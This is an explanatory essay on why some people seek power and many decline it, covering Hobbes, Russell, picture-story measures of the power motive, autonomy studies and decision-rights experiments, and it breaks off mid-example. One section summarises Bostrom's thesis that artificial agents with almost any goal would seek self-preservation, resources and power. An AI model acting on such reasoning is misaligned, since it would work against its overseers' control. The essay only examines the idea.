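# Why Some People Seek Power and Many Do Not

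## What is power, and why would people with other goals want it?

Power is control over outcomes or resources that matter to other people. A landlord has power over a tenant, and an editor has power over a writer waiting for an answer. Power helps its holder get things done, so it looks useful for almost any purpose, good or bad. Yet many people do not want as much of it as they can get. Capable employees turn down promotions, and most citizens never stand for office. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have each studied parts of this puzzle, often using the same word for different things.

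### Power, influence, autonomy and status

A head nurse on a hospital ward draws up the rota, approves leave and writes the yearly appraisals. The other nurses care a good deal about these things, so she has power over them even in a week when she changes nothing. When she moves someone from nights to days, she affects what that nurse does and gets. This part of power is called influence, or "social power" in some papers.

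Autonomy is freedom from other people's control over one's own outcomes (some papers call it "personal power"). The head nurse may have less of it than an agency nurse who picks her own shifts and directs nobody, because the hospital's managers set the head nurse's budget and staffing, and she has to come in if two nurses call in sick on a Sunday. Status is the respect and admiration that others give voluntarily, so managers can't give it to a new head nurse the way they can give her control of the rota. The person with the most status on the ward may be a nurse with thirty years' experience whom the juniors consult first.

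These definitions are common but not universal. *How to Get the Biggest Slice of the Cake*, a comparison of young children with other primates, describes power and status in much the same way. Guinote (2016), in a review of research on social power, also counts the ability to influence another person's thoughts and feelings as power. By that definition, a persuasive friend who controls nothing would have power.

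People's own accounts of their lives also suggest that influence and autonomy are separate. Leach, Weick and Lammers, in *Does Influence Beget Autonomy?*, asked 298 people at a European university to describe one event they remembered. Depending on the group, it was a time when they controlled others, had no control over others, were free of others' control or were under it; a comparison group described a trip to buy groceries. Everyone then rated how much influence and autonomy they had had at the time. The researchers combined the answers with those from earlier experiments in a meta-analysis, which merges the results of several studies into one estimate. People who remembered controlling others reported only 0.15 standard deviations more autonomy than people who remembered having no such control (a standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread). The margin of error ran from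 −0.47 to 0.77, so the true difference could be a gain in autonomy or a loss.

In a second study, Leach and colleagues asked 266 students about their lives in general and found a correlation of 0.21 between influence and autonomy. A correlation describes how closely two measures rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no such link. At 0.21, differences in one measure account for only about 4% of the differences in the other. The link was stronger among people with little power and faded among those with more. Most of these students were women of about twenty, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about head nurses. But the pattern makes sense, because people under someone else's control seldom have much influence over anybody, and gaining influence does not necessarily free them from that control.

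### Power as a means

The classic argument that people with other goals will want power comes from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes saw in all mankind a "perpetual and restless desire of power after power". He thought happiness consists in satisfying one desire after another, so people want some assurance that they can satisfy their future desires as well as their present ones. But others compete for the same things, so Hobbes argued that people can secure what they have only by acquiring more. Even someone who isn't greedy and would be content with moderate power has to seek more, because he cannot otherwise be sure of keeping what he has. Hobbes noted that kings, who have the most power, work to secure it through laws at home and wars abroad.

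Two chapters later, Hobbes added another reason to seek power. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Their neighbours might gladly live "at ease within modest bounds", but they could not survive for long by only defending themselves, so they have to expand too. A few people who enjoy power can therefore lead everyone else to seek it as a means of survival.

This argument depends on insecurity, as Hobbes knew. In the same chapter where he describes the restless desire for power, he observed that love of ease, fear of death and even the desire for knowledge incline people to obey a common power, which spares them the work of protecting themselves. A staff nurse with a contract, a union and a labour court behind her is in roughly that position. She can keep what she has without becoming head nurse, so wanting to keep it no longer gives her a reason to seek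 more power.

The word "power" also has a wide sense and a narrow one. Hobbes defined a person's power as the present means to obtain some future apparent good, and Bertrand Russell, in *Power* (1938), defined power as the production of intended effects. These definitions are wide enough to include strength, money and skill, so it is nearly a truism that people with goals want power in this sense. Power in the narrow sense, control over other people, is only one means among many, and often a demanding one. A nurse who wants safer handovers between shifts might do better to persuade her colleagues, or to find a ward that already does handovers well. Whether people with goals will want power in the narrow sense is an empirical question.

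### Power as an end

Hobbes's conqueror, who goes on past the point of safety, wants something other than security. Russell distinguished between wanting power as a means and wanting it as an end, and later researchers have mostly kept that distinction. People who want power as a means start with another goal and seek power in order to reach it, whereas those who want it for its own sake pick whichever goals look achievable. In Russell's example, one politician enters public life to get certain measures passed, while another adopts whatever programme looks likely to bring personal success.

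One nurse might apply to be head of her ward because she wants safer handovers, and she would be nearly as pleased if a colleague got the job and introduced them. Another might want the job first and find out afterwards which reforms the managers favour. The two could give identical interviews. *The Allures of Power* (Gidseg, 2025) describes the difference in terms that an experimenter can use. Someone who cares only about what other people end up with doesn't mind who brings it about. The intrinsic value of power is what a person can get only by being the one who chooses. It might come from the range of options open to her, from knowing that the choice is hers, or from others knowing it.

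Power can also have negative intrinsic value. *Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) reports that some people give up money to avoid deciding what others receive. Someone who dislikes having power may still accept a post for the good it allows her to do.

Russell called the love of power one of the strongest human motives, but a very unevenly distributed one, held in check by love of ease, love of pleasure and sometimes love of approval. He thought it almost universal in limited forms and rare in its absolute form. A woman who enjoys running her household, for example, may shrink from the power of a prime minister. He also thought that people like power when they believe they are competent to handle the business in question, and prefer to follow a leader when they know they are not. He mentioned a further group who withdraw to the frontier or to a monastery rather than command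 or obey.

Russell was well read, but he had no measurements to support these observations. He argued that where posts are open to all, the people who most desire power are the most likely to get it, so office-holders will usually be fonder of power than the average person. A study of only ministers and chief executives would therefore overestimate how much people in general want to rule.

### A thesis about any agent with goals

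Hobbes was writing about human beings, with their fears and rivalries. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more general version of the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which considers how advanced artificial agents would behave. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those aims, even if their final goals are very different.

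Bostrom's own list includes self-preservation, better technology and the acquisition of resources. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that power has little explicit role in it. Later writers added power, partly because most items on the list are ways of becoming more powerful, though some philosophers dispute the addition. The thesis also doesn't require people to crave these things. Bostrom gives the example of tax returns, which people with all sorts of aims file because not filing brings trouble that would get in the way of those aims. Hardly anyone would call this a drive to file taxes.

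People are a natural test of the thesis because they meet its conditions fairly well and there are many of them. Their final goals vary, from raising children to proving theorems. They can reason from ends to means, and their societies offer recognised routes to power that some take and others don't. If power is worth pursuing for nearly any goal, people with very different goals should take those routes. Bostrom used human cases to work out the thesis's qualifications. People often do without useful knowledge because it takes time to acquire and they can rely on someone else's expertise. They do gather resources far beyond their biological needs, but in his view much of that is for status, friends and influence.

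Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster among all possible minds, and says evolution has given them social appetites that other kinds of agent might lack. So a person who seeks power may do so from an inherited liking for it rather than from calculation. Refusals are more informative in one respect, because they show that having goals does not by itself make someone seek power. They do not refute the thesis, which is about tendencies and allows that seeking power can have drawbacks, but we still need to find out why people refuse.

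### A rule for sorting the reasons

A simple inequality keeps the possible reasons apart. A person seeks power when

p(B + I − H) > C

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and B is the gain to the person's other goals if it does. I is the intrinsic value of power, which may be negative. H is the burden of holding power, such as longer hours, blame and hard decisions, and C is what the person loses by trying, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The rule is an aid to explanation. People rarely do this calculation, and no one should expect to measure all five terms on one scale. The rule also assumes that a failed attempt brings nothing good and that the person neither likes nor dislikes risk.

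Suppose a staff nurse is considering an application for the head post. She puts her chance at one half, and in some arbitrary unit B is 10, I is 2, H is 6 and C is 2. The attempt is worth 3 to her and costs 2, so she applies. Changing any one term can reverse the decision:

| Her situation | p(B + I − H) | C | Does she apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | 0.5 × (10 + 2 − 6) = 3 | 2 | Yes |
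| The managers already have a favourite, so p is 0.3 | 0.3 × (10 + 2 − 6) = 1.8 | 2 | No |
| Whoever gets the post will make most of the changes she wants, so B is 7 | 0.5 × (7 + 2 − 6) = 1.5 | 2 | No |
| She dislikes having colleagues at her disposal, so I is −2 | 0.5 × (10 − 2 − 6) = 1 | 2 | No |
| The post brings weekend calls and blame for others' errors, so H is 9 | 0.5 × (10 + 2 − 9) = 1.5 | 2 | No |
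| Applicants must first take a long management course, so C is 4 | 0.5 × (10 + 2 − 6) = 3 | 4 | No |

Hobbes and Bostrom give reasons to think that B is positive for nearly everyone, but that isn't enough to make the inequality true. B also depends on what would happen if the person didn't take power. In Hobbes's world without a common power, the alternative to ruling may be ruin, so B is enormous. B is much smaller on a well-run ward, where a competent colleague would take charge instead.

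I and H are harder to separate in practice than in the algebra. Gidseg notes that some people may relish having others at their mercy while others feel burdened by responsibility, and counts both feelings as part of what the freedom to choose is worth in itself. It is useful to distinguish power aversion from responsibility aversion. Power aversion is a dislike of having power over others at all, and it makes I negative. Responsibility aversion is a reluctance to make decisions whose consequences fall on others, and it adds to H. A hospital could ease responsibility aversion by having a committee share the hard decisions, but that might do nothing for power aversion.

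The rule also explains why some refusals are easier to interpret than others. When managers simply offer a nurse the post, p is close to 1 and C is close to 0, so a refusal suggests that B + I − H is negative, meaning she would rather not have the job. In that case, neither an easier application nor better odds would lead her to apply. A nurse who has never applied might have the same reason or any of the others, and she might accept if somebody asked her.

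## How is a need for power measured, and what does it predict?

In the inequality p(B + I − H) > C, I stands for what power is worth to a person apart from its results. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tried to measure something close to it, which they call the "need for power" or "power motive". They measure the explicit power motive with questionnaires in which people rate how much they like being in charge. They estimate the implicit power motive, a disposition to find having impact on others rewarding, without asking about power. People make up stories about pictures, and trained coders count how often the characters try to affect one another. The two methods give almost unrelated results, so someone can easily rank high on one and low on the other.

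### The Picture Story Exercise

The American psychologist David McClelland and his colleagues developed the story method because they thought people could not observe many of their own motives. *Measuring implicit motives* (Schultheiss and Pang, 2007) explains how to run its present form, the Picture Story Exercise. The researcher chooses four to eight pictures of people, such as a ship's captain who seems to be arguing with someone, two trapeze artists in mid-air or a couple by a river. Participants look at a picture for ten to fifteen seconds. Then it disappears, and they have about five minutes to write a story about who the people are, what led to the scene, what they are thinking and wishing for, and how everything turns out. Six pictures take about half an hour. The researcher avoids calling the exercise a test and keeps any stopwatch out of sight, because pressure can itself arouse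 motives.

The choice of pictures matters. Nearly everyone who sees one boxer punching another will write about a fight, so that picture can't separate people who think readily about power from people who don't. A picture of a boxer staring into space works better, because one participant may write about a knockout victory, another about a rest between training sessions, and a third about an evening with his sweetheart. In *Assessing Implicit Motives in U.S. College Students*, Pang and Schultheiss gave six pictures to 323 American students and found marked differences in how much motive imagery each picture drew out. The pattern closely resembled an earlier one from German students, so it probably isn't specific to one campus.

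Most researchers now code the stories with a manual that the psychologist David Winter published in 1994. The manual has six categories of power imagery (Schultheiss, 2013, *Are implicit motives revealed in mere words?*). Coders look for them in what characters do, feel, wish for or intend, in the past, present or future. The examples in the table are invented.

| What the character does or wants | Example |
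|---|---|
| Acts in a strong, forceful way | She slams the door in the salesman's face. |
| Controls or manipulates others | He reads his daughter's messages every night. |
| Tries to persuade or convince | She argues with the captain until he turns back. |
| Gives help or advice that nobody requested | He tells his neighbour how to prune her roses. |
| Wants to impress, or cares about fame or prestige | He hopes the whole reunion will notice the car. |
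| Stirs strong emotions in others without sharing them | The crowd weeps as she walks off the stage. |

Small differences in wording can change the score. Suppose two people write about a picture of a hospital ward:

- "Without being asked, Maria shows the new nurse how to lift the patient."
- "The new nurse asks Maria how to lift the patient, and Maria shows her."

The sentence in which Maria gives the lesson unasked earns one point for power, because unsolicited help counts toward the score. The sentence in which the nurse asks for the lesson earns none, although Maria does the same thing in both. Whether the writer admires or dislikes Maria doesn't affect the score.

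As the table shows, power imagery is mostly about influence. None of these characters needs to control a budget, manage staff or hold a title. People with high scores readily think about affecting others, and they might be as happy teaching as working in government.

Longer stories have more room for power images, so researchers usually correct for length. One way is to divide the number of images by the number of words. Someone with 8 images in 800 words has a rate of 10 per thousand words, and someone with 6 in 400 has a rate of 15, so the correction reverses their order. Another way is to estimate how many images people normally produce in a story of that length and score each person by the difference between their count and the estimate.

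New coders practise on stories that an expert has already coded until their agreement with the expert reaches 85%. A simple percentage of matching sentences would be far too lenient. Ring (2026), in *Comparing automated Implicit Motive models*, counts 189 sentences with power imagery among the 1,358 in Winter's training material, so a coder who never marked anything would match the expert on about 86% of them. Winter's formula ignores the sentences that both coders leave blank. It doubles the number of images on which they agree and divides by the total number the two coders found. If one coder finds 20 images, the other finds 24 and they agree on 18, the result is 36/44, or 0.82, so the new coder needs more practice.

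Schultheiss says coding one participant's stories takes 20 to 30 minutes, and researchers usually have two people code every story. A study of 100 participants needs more than 80 hours of coding, which helps explain why many psychologists prefer questionnaires.

### Where the categories came from

Winter and his predecessors used experiments to develop a system for scoring the need for power in stories. They aroused the motive in one group of people, left another group alone, and asked both to write about the same pictures. Themes that appeared more often in the aroused group's stories went into the coding system.

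In 1957 Joseph Veroff built the original system for scoring the need for power, using stories from students who were running for student office and waiting for the result. High scorers behaved assertively in some later studies but not in others. Schultheiss and Pang report that researchers came to see the scores as a sign of fear of weakness. High scorers wanted to control the means of influence to keep others from using influence against them, much like Hobbes's man who seeks more power only to keep what he has. The setting may have contributed to this fear, because candidates waiting for a count have a defeat to worry about. In 1973 Winter rebuilt the system around the wish to have impact, drawing on other studies that aroused the power motive, including one in which business students watched a film of John F. Kennedy's inauguration.

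This history gives the exercise an advantage over most questionnaires, whose designers usually start from their own idea of what a power-seeker would agree with. There is experimental evidence that power imagery rises when something brings power to mind. But an inauguration film also stirs people in other ways, and a waiting candidate is tense, so some themes could have entered the scoring system because people write them when they are excited for any reason.

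### The reliability dispute

Test designers usually check whether the parts of a test agree with one another. In a good vocabulary test, people who know more of the odd-numbered words also know more of the even-numbered ones. The usual measure, internal consistency, has a maximum of 1, and questionnaire designers want at least 0.7. Schultheiss and Pang give a typical range of 0.20 to 0.50 for the Picture Story Exercise (PSE). For example, someone who writes about a tyrannical captain may then write a tender story about the boxer. Gruber and Kreuzpointner observe in *Measuring the Reliability of PSE* that the standard methods mostly yield unacceptable values for tests of this type.

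Defenders of the exercise answer that internal consistency is the wrong standard. John Atkinson, who had worked with McClelland, compared a motive to a need that comes and goes. Writing a story full of power satisfies the need for a while, so the next story contains less of it, and the scores of people with a strong motive should vary the most from story to story. This explanation can be tested. In 1982 Reuman found that scores predicted behaviour better when they varied so much that their internal consistency was negative than when they were steadier.

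Schultheiss and Schultheiss give a different reply in *Implicit Motive Profile Analysis* (2014), based on "if-then" patterns. One person might write about who gets their way if the picture shows a couple, but about something else if it shows a contest, while another person does the reverse. On this account, the total score reflects how many kinds of situation arouse a person's need for power, and there is no reason to expect the scores on different pictures to agree. Similarly, a doctor who counts a patient's allergies doesn't expect everyone who is allergic to cats to be allergic to penicillin.

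If people have such patterns, their scores should be fairly similar when they see the pictures again. Schultheiss and Pang combined the available studies in which people took the exercise twice, and estimated that the two scores correlated at 0.71 after a day, 0.60 after a week, 0.52 after a month and 0.37 after a year. Scores were more stable when people saw the same pictures both times, which could be due to if-then patterns or to people remembering their earlier stories. The exercise therefore does pick up something that lasts, and a correlation of 0.37 after a year is enough for comparing large groups, but an employer who judged an applicant on one sitting would often be wrong.

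### Why the stories and the questionnaires disagree

Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, combined 49 papers with 6,151 participants who had both written stories and described their own motives. After correction for measurement error, scores from the stories and the self-descriptions correlated at 0.139 for the need for achievement, 0.116 for the need for affiliation (friendly relations with others), and 0.038 for the need for power. The margin of error for power ran from −0.055 to 0.131. The power estimate rests on only 20 of the samples, with 2,282 people, and most samples in the meta-analysis were students. Still, a correlation of 0.038 means that differences in one measure account for about 0.14% of the differences in the other.

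McClelland's explanation was that people have two separate sets of motives. Implicit motives work through feeling and guide spontaneous behaviour, while explicit motives are part of how people see themselves and guide their decisions. A simpler, sceptical explanation is that the story exercise is a poor test, and poor tests don't correlate much with anything.

We can check part of the sceptic's case with arithmetic. Random error in two tests shrinks the correlation between them, and researchers can correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Köllner and Schultheiss used agreement between coders, which averaged about 0.86, as the reliability of the stories. That figure is generous, because coders can agree perfectly about stories that would have been quite different on another day. If we instead use the pessimistic figure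 of 0.30 from the internal consistency studies, and 0.75 for the questionnaires, the observed correlation of 0.026 becomes 0.026/√(0.30 × 0.75), or about 0.05. Even the top of its margin of error, 0.098, rises only to about 0.21, so random error could be hiding at most a modest link.

Some people may also hide their wish for power, since admitting to a love of power is less respectable than admitting to a love of friends or hard work. Köllner and Schultheiss therefore expected the link between implicit and self-reported motives to be weaker for power than for affiliation or achievement. The results went in that direction, but the margins of error for the three motives overlap, so they don't establish that power differs from the other two.

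The two kinds of measure also differ in format, since one uses stories about a captain and a boxer and the other asks whether you enjoy giving orders. To address this, Schultheiss, Yankova and colleagues (2009), in *Are implicit and explicit motive measures statistically independent?*, wrote a questionnaire based on the same pictures and the kinds of response that coders look for in the stories. Köllner and Schultheiss cite the results as further evidence that the two kinds of measure overlap little. They also found that the link was weaker in more recent studies. They suspect that early researchers, who hoped to replace the laborious stories with questionnaires, tended to publish the studies in which the two agreed.

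So random error and mismatched formats, two of the sceptic's explanations, do not account for the gap. The figures are compatible with McClelland's claim that people have two sets of motives, but they would look much the same if the stories reliably measured something other than a wish for power. Only the arousal experiments and the stories' record of predicting behaviour can rule that out.

The gap also matters for explaining why people do or don't seek office. Schultheiss and Pang describe a 1989 experiment by Monica Biernat in which the implicit achievement motive predicted how well people did on a mathematics task but not whether they chose to lead a group on another task. If the implicit power motive works the same way, it may help predict how a head nurse behaves on the ward but be of little use in predicting whether she applied for the post.

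### Asking people about dominance, prestige and leadership

Questionnaires have their own problem because "wanting power" can mean several things. *The Dominance, Prestige, and Leadership Account of Social Power Motives* (Suessenbach et al., 2019) argues that older scales mixed three different wishes together, and it introduces a scale that scores each one separately. People with a strong dominance motive want to make others obey, by pressure if necessary. Those with a strong prestige motive want others to admire them for their abilities, and those with a strong leadership motive want to take charge of a group and be responsible for it.

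Three nurses could therefore give the same answer to "I would like to be an important person on my ward" for different reasons. One wants her colleagues to be a little afraid of her, another wants them to ask for her advice, and a third wants to run the ward. The second nurse wants status, and she might turn down the head post if she expected it to make her unpopular.

Suessenbach and colleagues found that the three motives are linked to different traits. The dominance motive is linked to anger and verbal aggression, for example, and the prestige motive to a fear of losing one's reputation. These are mostly links between self-descriptions, so they show that people distinguish the motives when describing themselves, but they are weaker evidence about what people do when a post opens up. The scale also depends on people being willing to admit that they like to intimidate others.

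### Coding by language model

Researchers have wanted a computer to do the coding since the 1960s, but for a long time the results for power were poor. Early programs counted words from a list, such as "influence" or "struggle". Schultheiss reports that scores from one set of lists correlated with expert coding at 0.41 to 0.73 for power and 0.73 to 0.87 for achievement. Power imagery usually depends on the meaning of a whole sentence. For example, no single word in the sentence about Maria's unrequested lesson would identify it as power imagery.

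Language models can take the whole sentence into account. Nilsson and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'*, trained models on 85,028 sentences that people had already coded, then tested them on stories by other writers. For each writer's total power score, agreement between the model and human coders was 0.87, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.90 when the researchers adapted the underlying language model to the task, according to the paper's supplement. The equivalent figure for a single human coder averaged 0.75 in earlier studies. When three new coders reviewed sentences on which the model and the original coders strongly disagreed, they sided with the model 85% of the time.

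The claim in the title needs some qualification. The human average comes from only four studies, with different stories, so people and models were not tested on the same material. The supplement also reports an agreement of only about 0.65 for power when the researchers compared scores for single sentences rather than for whole people. The model makes many small mistakes that cancel out over thirty or forty sentences, so it works well enough for a personality score but is much less reliable for a claim about one remark in a speech.

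Pang, Ring and Huang (2026) trained a competing model on more than 350,000 sentences, according to Ring (2026) in *Motivational Computing*. Ring tested it on Winter's training sentences alongside the model from Nilsson's group and the Automated Motive Coder, which Brede and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Automatically Coding Implicit Motives in Picture Story Exercises*. Applying Winter's formula for agreement to Ring's counts for power gives 0.81 for Ring's own model, 0.70 for Nilsson's and 0.66 for Brede's. None of them would meet the 0.85 standard for human trainees, though coding sentences without their context is a hard test. The comparison was also not independent, because Ring helped build the highest-scoring model.

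Computer models that score text for motives can miss some that human coders recognize. In one sentence from Winter's manual, a woman remembers skating on a river with a friend who once pushed her through the ice, and the memory makes them laugh. Human coders score the sentence for both power and affiliation. Ring's model did too, but Brede's detected only power and Nilsson's detected neither. Ring reports that even the newest model has trouble with idiom and metaphor, and advises researchers to keep checking the scores by hand.

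### What the scores predict

Schultheiss and Pang describe a laboratory experiment in which participants had to persuade someone. Those who scored higher on the implicit power motive differed in their gestures, facial expressions and fluency, but not in what they said. High scorers also respond differently to winning and losing contests, which links the motive to research on testosterone.

In some of this work, researchers have a good deal of freedom to choose which pictures count toward the score. In one set of studies on competition, stories about pictures of people giving presentations predicted almost nothing, and the researchers dropped those pictures. They kept pictures of aggressive or competitive scenes, which predicted well. It can be reasonable to match pictures to the situation under study, but a score based on pictures chosen this way will look more accurate than it is until someone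 tests the same pictures on new people.

In *Power is the great motivator* (reprinted 2003), McClelland and David Burnham argued that a strong need for achievement doesn't make a good manager. People with that need like to do things themselves and get quick feedback, whereas a manager has to get results through others. McClelland proposed that good managers have a "leadership motive pattern", which combines a moderate or strong need for power, a weaker need for affiliation, and high "activity inhibition", a kind of self-restraint that coders measure by counting the word "not" in the stories. A weak need for affiliation is supposed to help because managers who badly want to be liked make exceptions for individuals, which everyone else resents.

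In *Leadership Motive Pattern and Long-Term Success in Management* (1982), McClelland and Richard Boyatzis tested whether the leadership motive pattern predicts promotion. They used stories that men had written when they joined the American Telephone and Telegraph Company, and checked how far each had been promoted 8 and 16 years later. Men with the pattern had risen further on average, but only in non-technical jobs. In those jobs, the need for achievement helped only at the lower levels, where promotion depends more on a person's own work. Among managers with engineering responsibilities, none of the motives predicted promotion.

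This is the best design in the field, because the men wrote their stories years before anyone knew who would succeed. The effect held only for non-technical managers, which makes some sense, since an engineer's promotion may depend more on knowledge. But it also makes the result less secure, because checking groups separately makes it more likely that an effect will appear in one of them by chance.

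Attempts to repeat the finding haven't settled the matter. Winter reanalysed the telephone company's data in 1991 and got a similar result with a measure of responsibility in place of the count of "not", but he was studying the same men in the same firm. *Moving up the corporate ladder* (Jacobs and McClelland, 1994) extended the approach to a long-term study of women and men, though McClelland was again an author. *The power motive and managerial success* (Cornelius and Lane, 1984) tested the pattern independently of McClelland in a language-teaching company, but with only 21 centre managers and 18 curriculum directors. With 21 people, a correlation has to be above about 0.43 to be distinguished from chance by the usual standard, and few personality measures predict job performance that well.

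McClelland used activity inhibition to help explain why the need for power makes some people useful and others dangerous. He distinguished between a socialized power motive, which people satisfy through institutions and for the benefit of others, and a personalized one, which they satisfy by winning, showing off or pushing people around. In the 1960s and 1970s, his group found that men with strong power motives and little restraint tended to drink heavily and get into fights, while those with more restraint were more likely to hold office in organizations. Winter and Nicole Barenbaum later found a similar division in both sexes when they measured responsibility directly. The need for power was associated with responsible leadership in people who scored high on responsibility, and with drinking, aggression and similar behaviour in people who scored low.

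This distinction is easy to confuse with the one between power as a means and power as an end. A head nurse with a socialized motive still enjoys having an impact for its own sake, so her I is positive, but she enjoys it most when the ward benefits. Counting the word "not" is a strange way to detect self-restraint, and the method is supported more by its record of prediction than by any clear account of why it should work.

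Winter applied the method outside the laboratory, to speeches. In *Leader Appeal, Leader Performance, and the Motive Profiles of Leaders and Followers* (1987), he scored the first inaugural addresses of 34 American presidents, from George Washington to Ronald Reagan. Presidents whose speeches contained more power imagery tended to get higher ratings from historians and were more likely to take the country into war. A president's popularity with voters depended more on how closely his mix of motives matched the country's at the time.

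Speechwriters are an obvious problem. Winter's defence was that presidents choose their writers and approve the text, which is partly fair. I worry more about the circumstances in which a president takes office. If a war is approaching, he will talk about strength and struggle whatever his personality, and historians tend to rate wartime presidents highly. The circumstances would then produce the imagery, the war and the reputation, and with 34 cases it is hard to separate their effects from those of personality. Repeating the study on new presidents would mean waiting four or eight years for each one.

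According to Schultheiss, Winter found that power imagery rises and affiliation imagery falls in the exchanges between parties to an international crisis before it escalates into violence, and that the reverse happens before a peaceful settlement. Robert Hogenraad later found the same pattern by using a computer to count words in documents from real and fictional crises. His result supports the link between power imagery and conflict, but it doesn't show that the imagery measures personality, because the same leader's language can change within weeks.

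Studies of managers and presidents can help explain who rises or who starts wars. Like all studies of office-holders, though, they leave out people who considered the same career and decided against it.

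## Do people want power over others or freedom from them?

A nurse who applies to be head of her ward may want influence over the other nurses. Or she may want autonomy, because she is tired of managers changing her shifts at short notice and thinks the head nurse has more say over her own week. Her application looks the same either way, but if she only wants autonomy, the hospital could satisfy her by letting her choose her shifts.

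The Picture Story Exercise is little help in comparing the desire for power over others with the desire for freedom from their control, because its power score has no category for the second. To compare them, researchers have had to ask people about both desires or see what people will pay for.

### What people expect power to give them

In 2016 the social psychologist Joris Lammers and three colleagues published nine studies on why people want power. They proposed that people can experience a powerful position as influence over others or as autonomy from them. People who experienced power as autonomy wanted it more, while experiencing it as influence made no difference. Gaining autonomy reduced the desire for power, but gaining influence did not. The researchers concluded that people mostly want power to run their own lives.

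In one of the studies, half the participants imagined a job with a lot of autonomy and then considered swapping it for an influential one managing a team. The other half imagined managing a team and considered giving it up for more independence. According to Benefits Canada's *Autonomy cited as key factor in improving job satisfaction*, 74% of those who started with autonomy turned down the influential job, and 62% of those who started with a team gave it up.

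Including both starting points helps separate a preference for autonomy from inertia, because people tend to keep what they have, even when it is imaginary. If the preference and inertia each shift choices by a fixed amount, the preference has the larger effect, adding 18 percentage points to an even split, while inertia adds or subtracts 6 (50 + 18 + 6 = 74, and 50 + 18 − 6 = 62).

In *Autonomy could be the key to workplace happiness*, Cooper (2016) reports that people were nearly two and a half times as likely to take the job with more autonomy as the one with more influence. That ratio seems to compare the 62% of one group who gave up a team with the 26% of the other who gave up their autonomy, which makes the preference look a little stronger than it is. If the two groups were the same size, about 68% of participants preferred autonomy and 32% preferred influence, or roughly two to one.

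The promotion also came with no extra pay, according to a New York Magazine article quoted by the Cologne research centre C-SEB in its *Pressemitteilungen & Medienberichterstattung*. Real promotions usually bring a raise, and some of the people who refused this one would probably have accepted it for more money. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether people like managing for its own sake, but a poor guide to how many would turn down a real promotion.

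Two more of the nine studies used memories instead of imaginary jobs. The researchers recruited 205 people in the United States and 181 in India online, and gave them nearly the same memory task that Leach and colleagues later used. In the combined results of these and similar experiments, people who remembered being free of others' control reported 2.10 standard deviations more autonomy than people who remembered being under it. Those who remembered controlling others reported 1.62 standard deviations more influence than those who remembered having no such control. These differences are very large, so the memories did evoke the intended feelings. Lammers and his colleagues found that autonomy mattered more than influence in the United States, India and Europe.

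These findings all depend on what people say they want. Wanting freedom sounds better than wanting to boss people around, so some participants may have hidden a desire for influence, perhaps even from themselves. Lammers's studies are also evidence only about the explicit power motive, so we can learn little from them about whether people would enjoy influence once they had it.

A survey of people in real jobs supports the same conclusion as the experiments but has the same weakness. Univers' *Power is not addictive* reports that Lammers and researchers at the University of Groningen sent a questionnaire to highly educated readers of the Dutch magazine Intermediair and received about a thousand replies. Managers below the top level wanted power no more than non-managers did, and those at the very top wanted it least. Lammers suggests that people at the top already have the freedom they wanted.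 That may be right, but top managers also have little power left to gain and more reason than most to avoid seeming to want it.

### Can choice replace power?

M. Ena Inesi and colleagues (2011), in *Power and Choice*, argued that power and choice both give people a sense of control, so someone who lacks one should want more of the other. In one of their experiments, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control*, participants read about a boss or an employee and imagined themselves in that role, then considered buying ice cream or glasses from a shop with three options or a shop with fifteen. People who had imagined being the employee were willing to drive further or wait longer to use the shop with fifteen.

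Conversely, people whom the researchers deprived of choice expressed a stronger wish for a high-power position. People could be content with either power or choice alone, but those with neither were distinctly dissatisfied. Inesi suggested that employers could make low-level jobs more bearable by letting people choose their projects or how to do the work.

Because the experimenters changed one thing and measured the effect on another, these results are better evidence of cause and effect than a survey would be. Results about ice cream may not apply to careers, though, and imagining a dull job for a few minutes might make anyone want a treat.

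Inesi's theory treats power and choice as equals, each able to make up for a lack of the other. Lammers found something more lopsided, since only autonomy reduced the desire for power. The memory experiments that Leach and colleagues combined suggest how both could be right. They compared how much autonomy people had felt while controlling others with how much people had felt in other situations:

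| Controlling others, compared with | Difference in autonomy, in standard deviations | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Being under others' control | 1.41 more | 0.78 to 2.04 more |
| Buying groceries | 0.09 less | 0.69 less to 0.51 more |
| Being free of others' control | 0.70 less | 1.29 less to 0.11 less |

People in charge of others felt much freer than people under someone else's control, but about as free as people doing their shopping. Influence may therefore help someone escape a domineering boss without making an already independent person any freer.

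Leach and colleagues think this is because influence brings responsibility and scrutiny. Managers have to consider what their staff need and have their own work appraised. Leach and colleagues also suspect that people overestimate how free the powerful are, because tyrants and rich bankers come to mind more easily than conscientious department heads. If so, some people seek promotion to gain freedom that it won't give them.

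The researchers had expected influence to increase autonomy, and they made the comparisons with shopping and with being controlled only after finding that it did not, so these results need to be tested in a new study. The results also depend on the kind of event people chose to describe. Someone asked about controlling others may remember looking after a younger brother for the weekend, which involves influence but can be tiring.

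### Putting a price on a decision

Instead of relying on self-report, economists can measure how much money people will give up to make a decision themselves. They call the authority to make a particular decision a "decision right". Like power, a decision right can be worth having as a means to an end (instrumental value) or for its own sake (intrinsic value).

The two are hard to separate. A shop owner who won't let her assistant order the stock may enjoy ordering it, or she may expect the assistant to do it badly. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) uses a game to separate these reasons. One player, the principal, starts with the right to run a project and can hand it over to another player, the agent. Whoever runs the project chooses between two versions of it and decides how much effort to put in, from 0 to 100. The effort is also the percentage chance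 of success. It costs the person running the project 0.01 times its square in points, so an effort of 60 costs 36 points.

In one round, the principal earns 220 points if the project succeeds in her preferred version, 190 if it succeeds in the agent's, and 100 if it fails. If she runs the project herself with an effort of 60, which takes 36 points from her total, she has a 60% chance of ending with 184 points (220 − 36) and a 40% chance of ending with 64 (100 − 36), for an average of 136.

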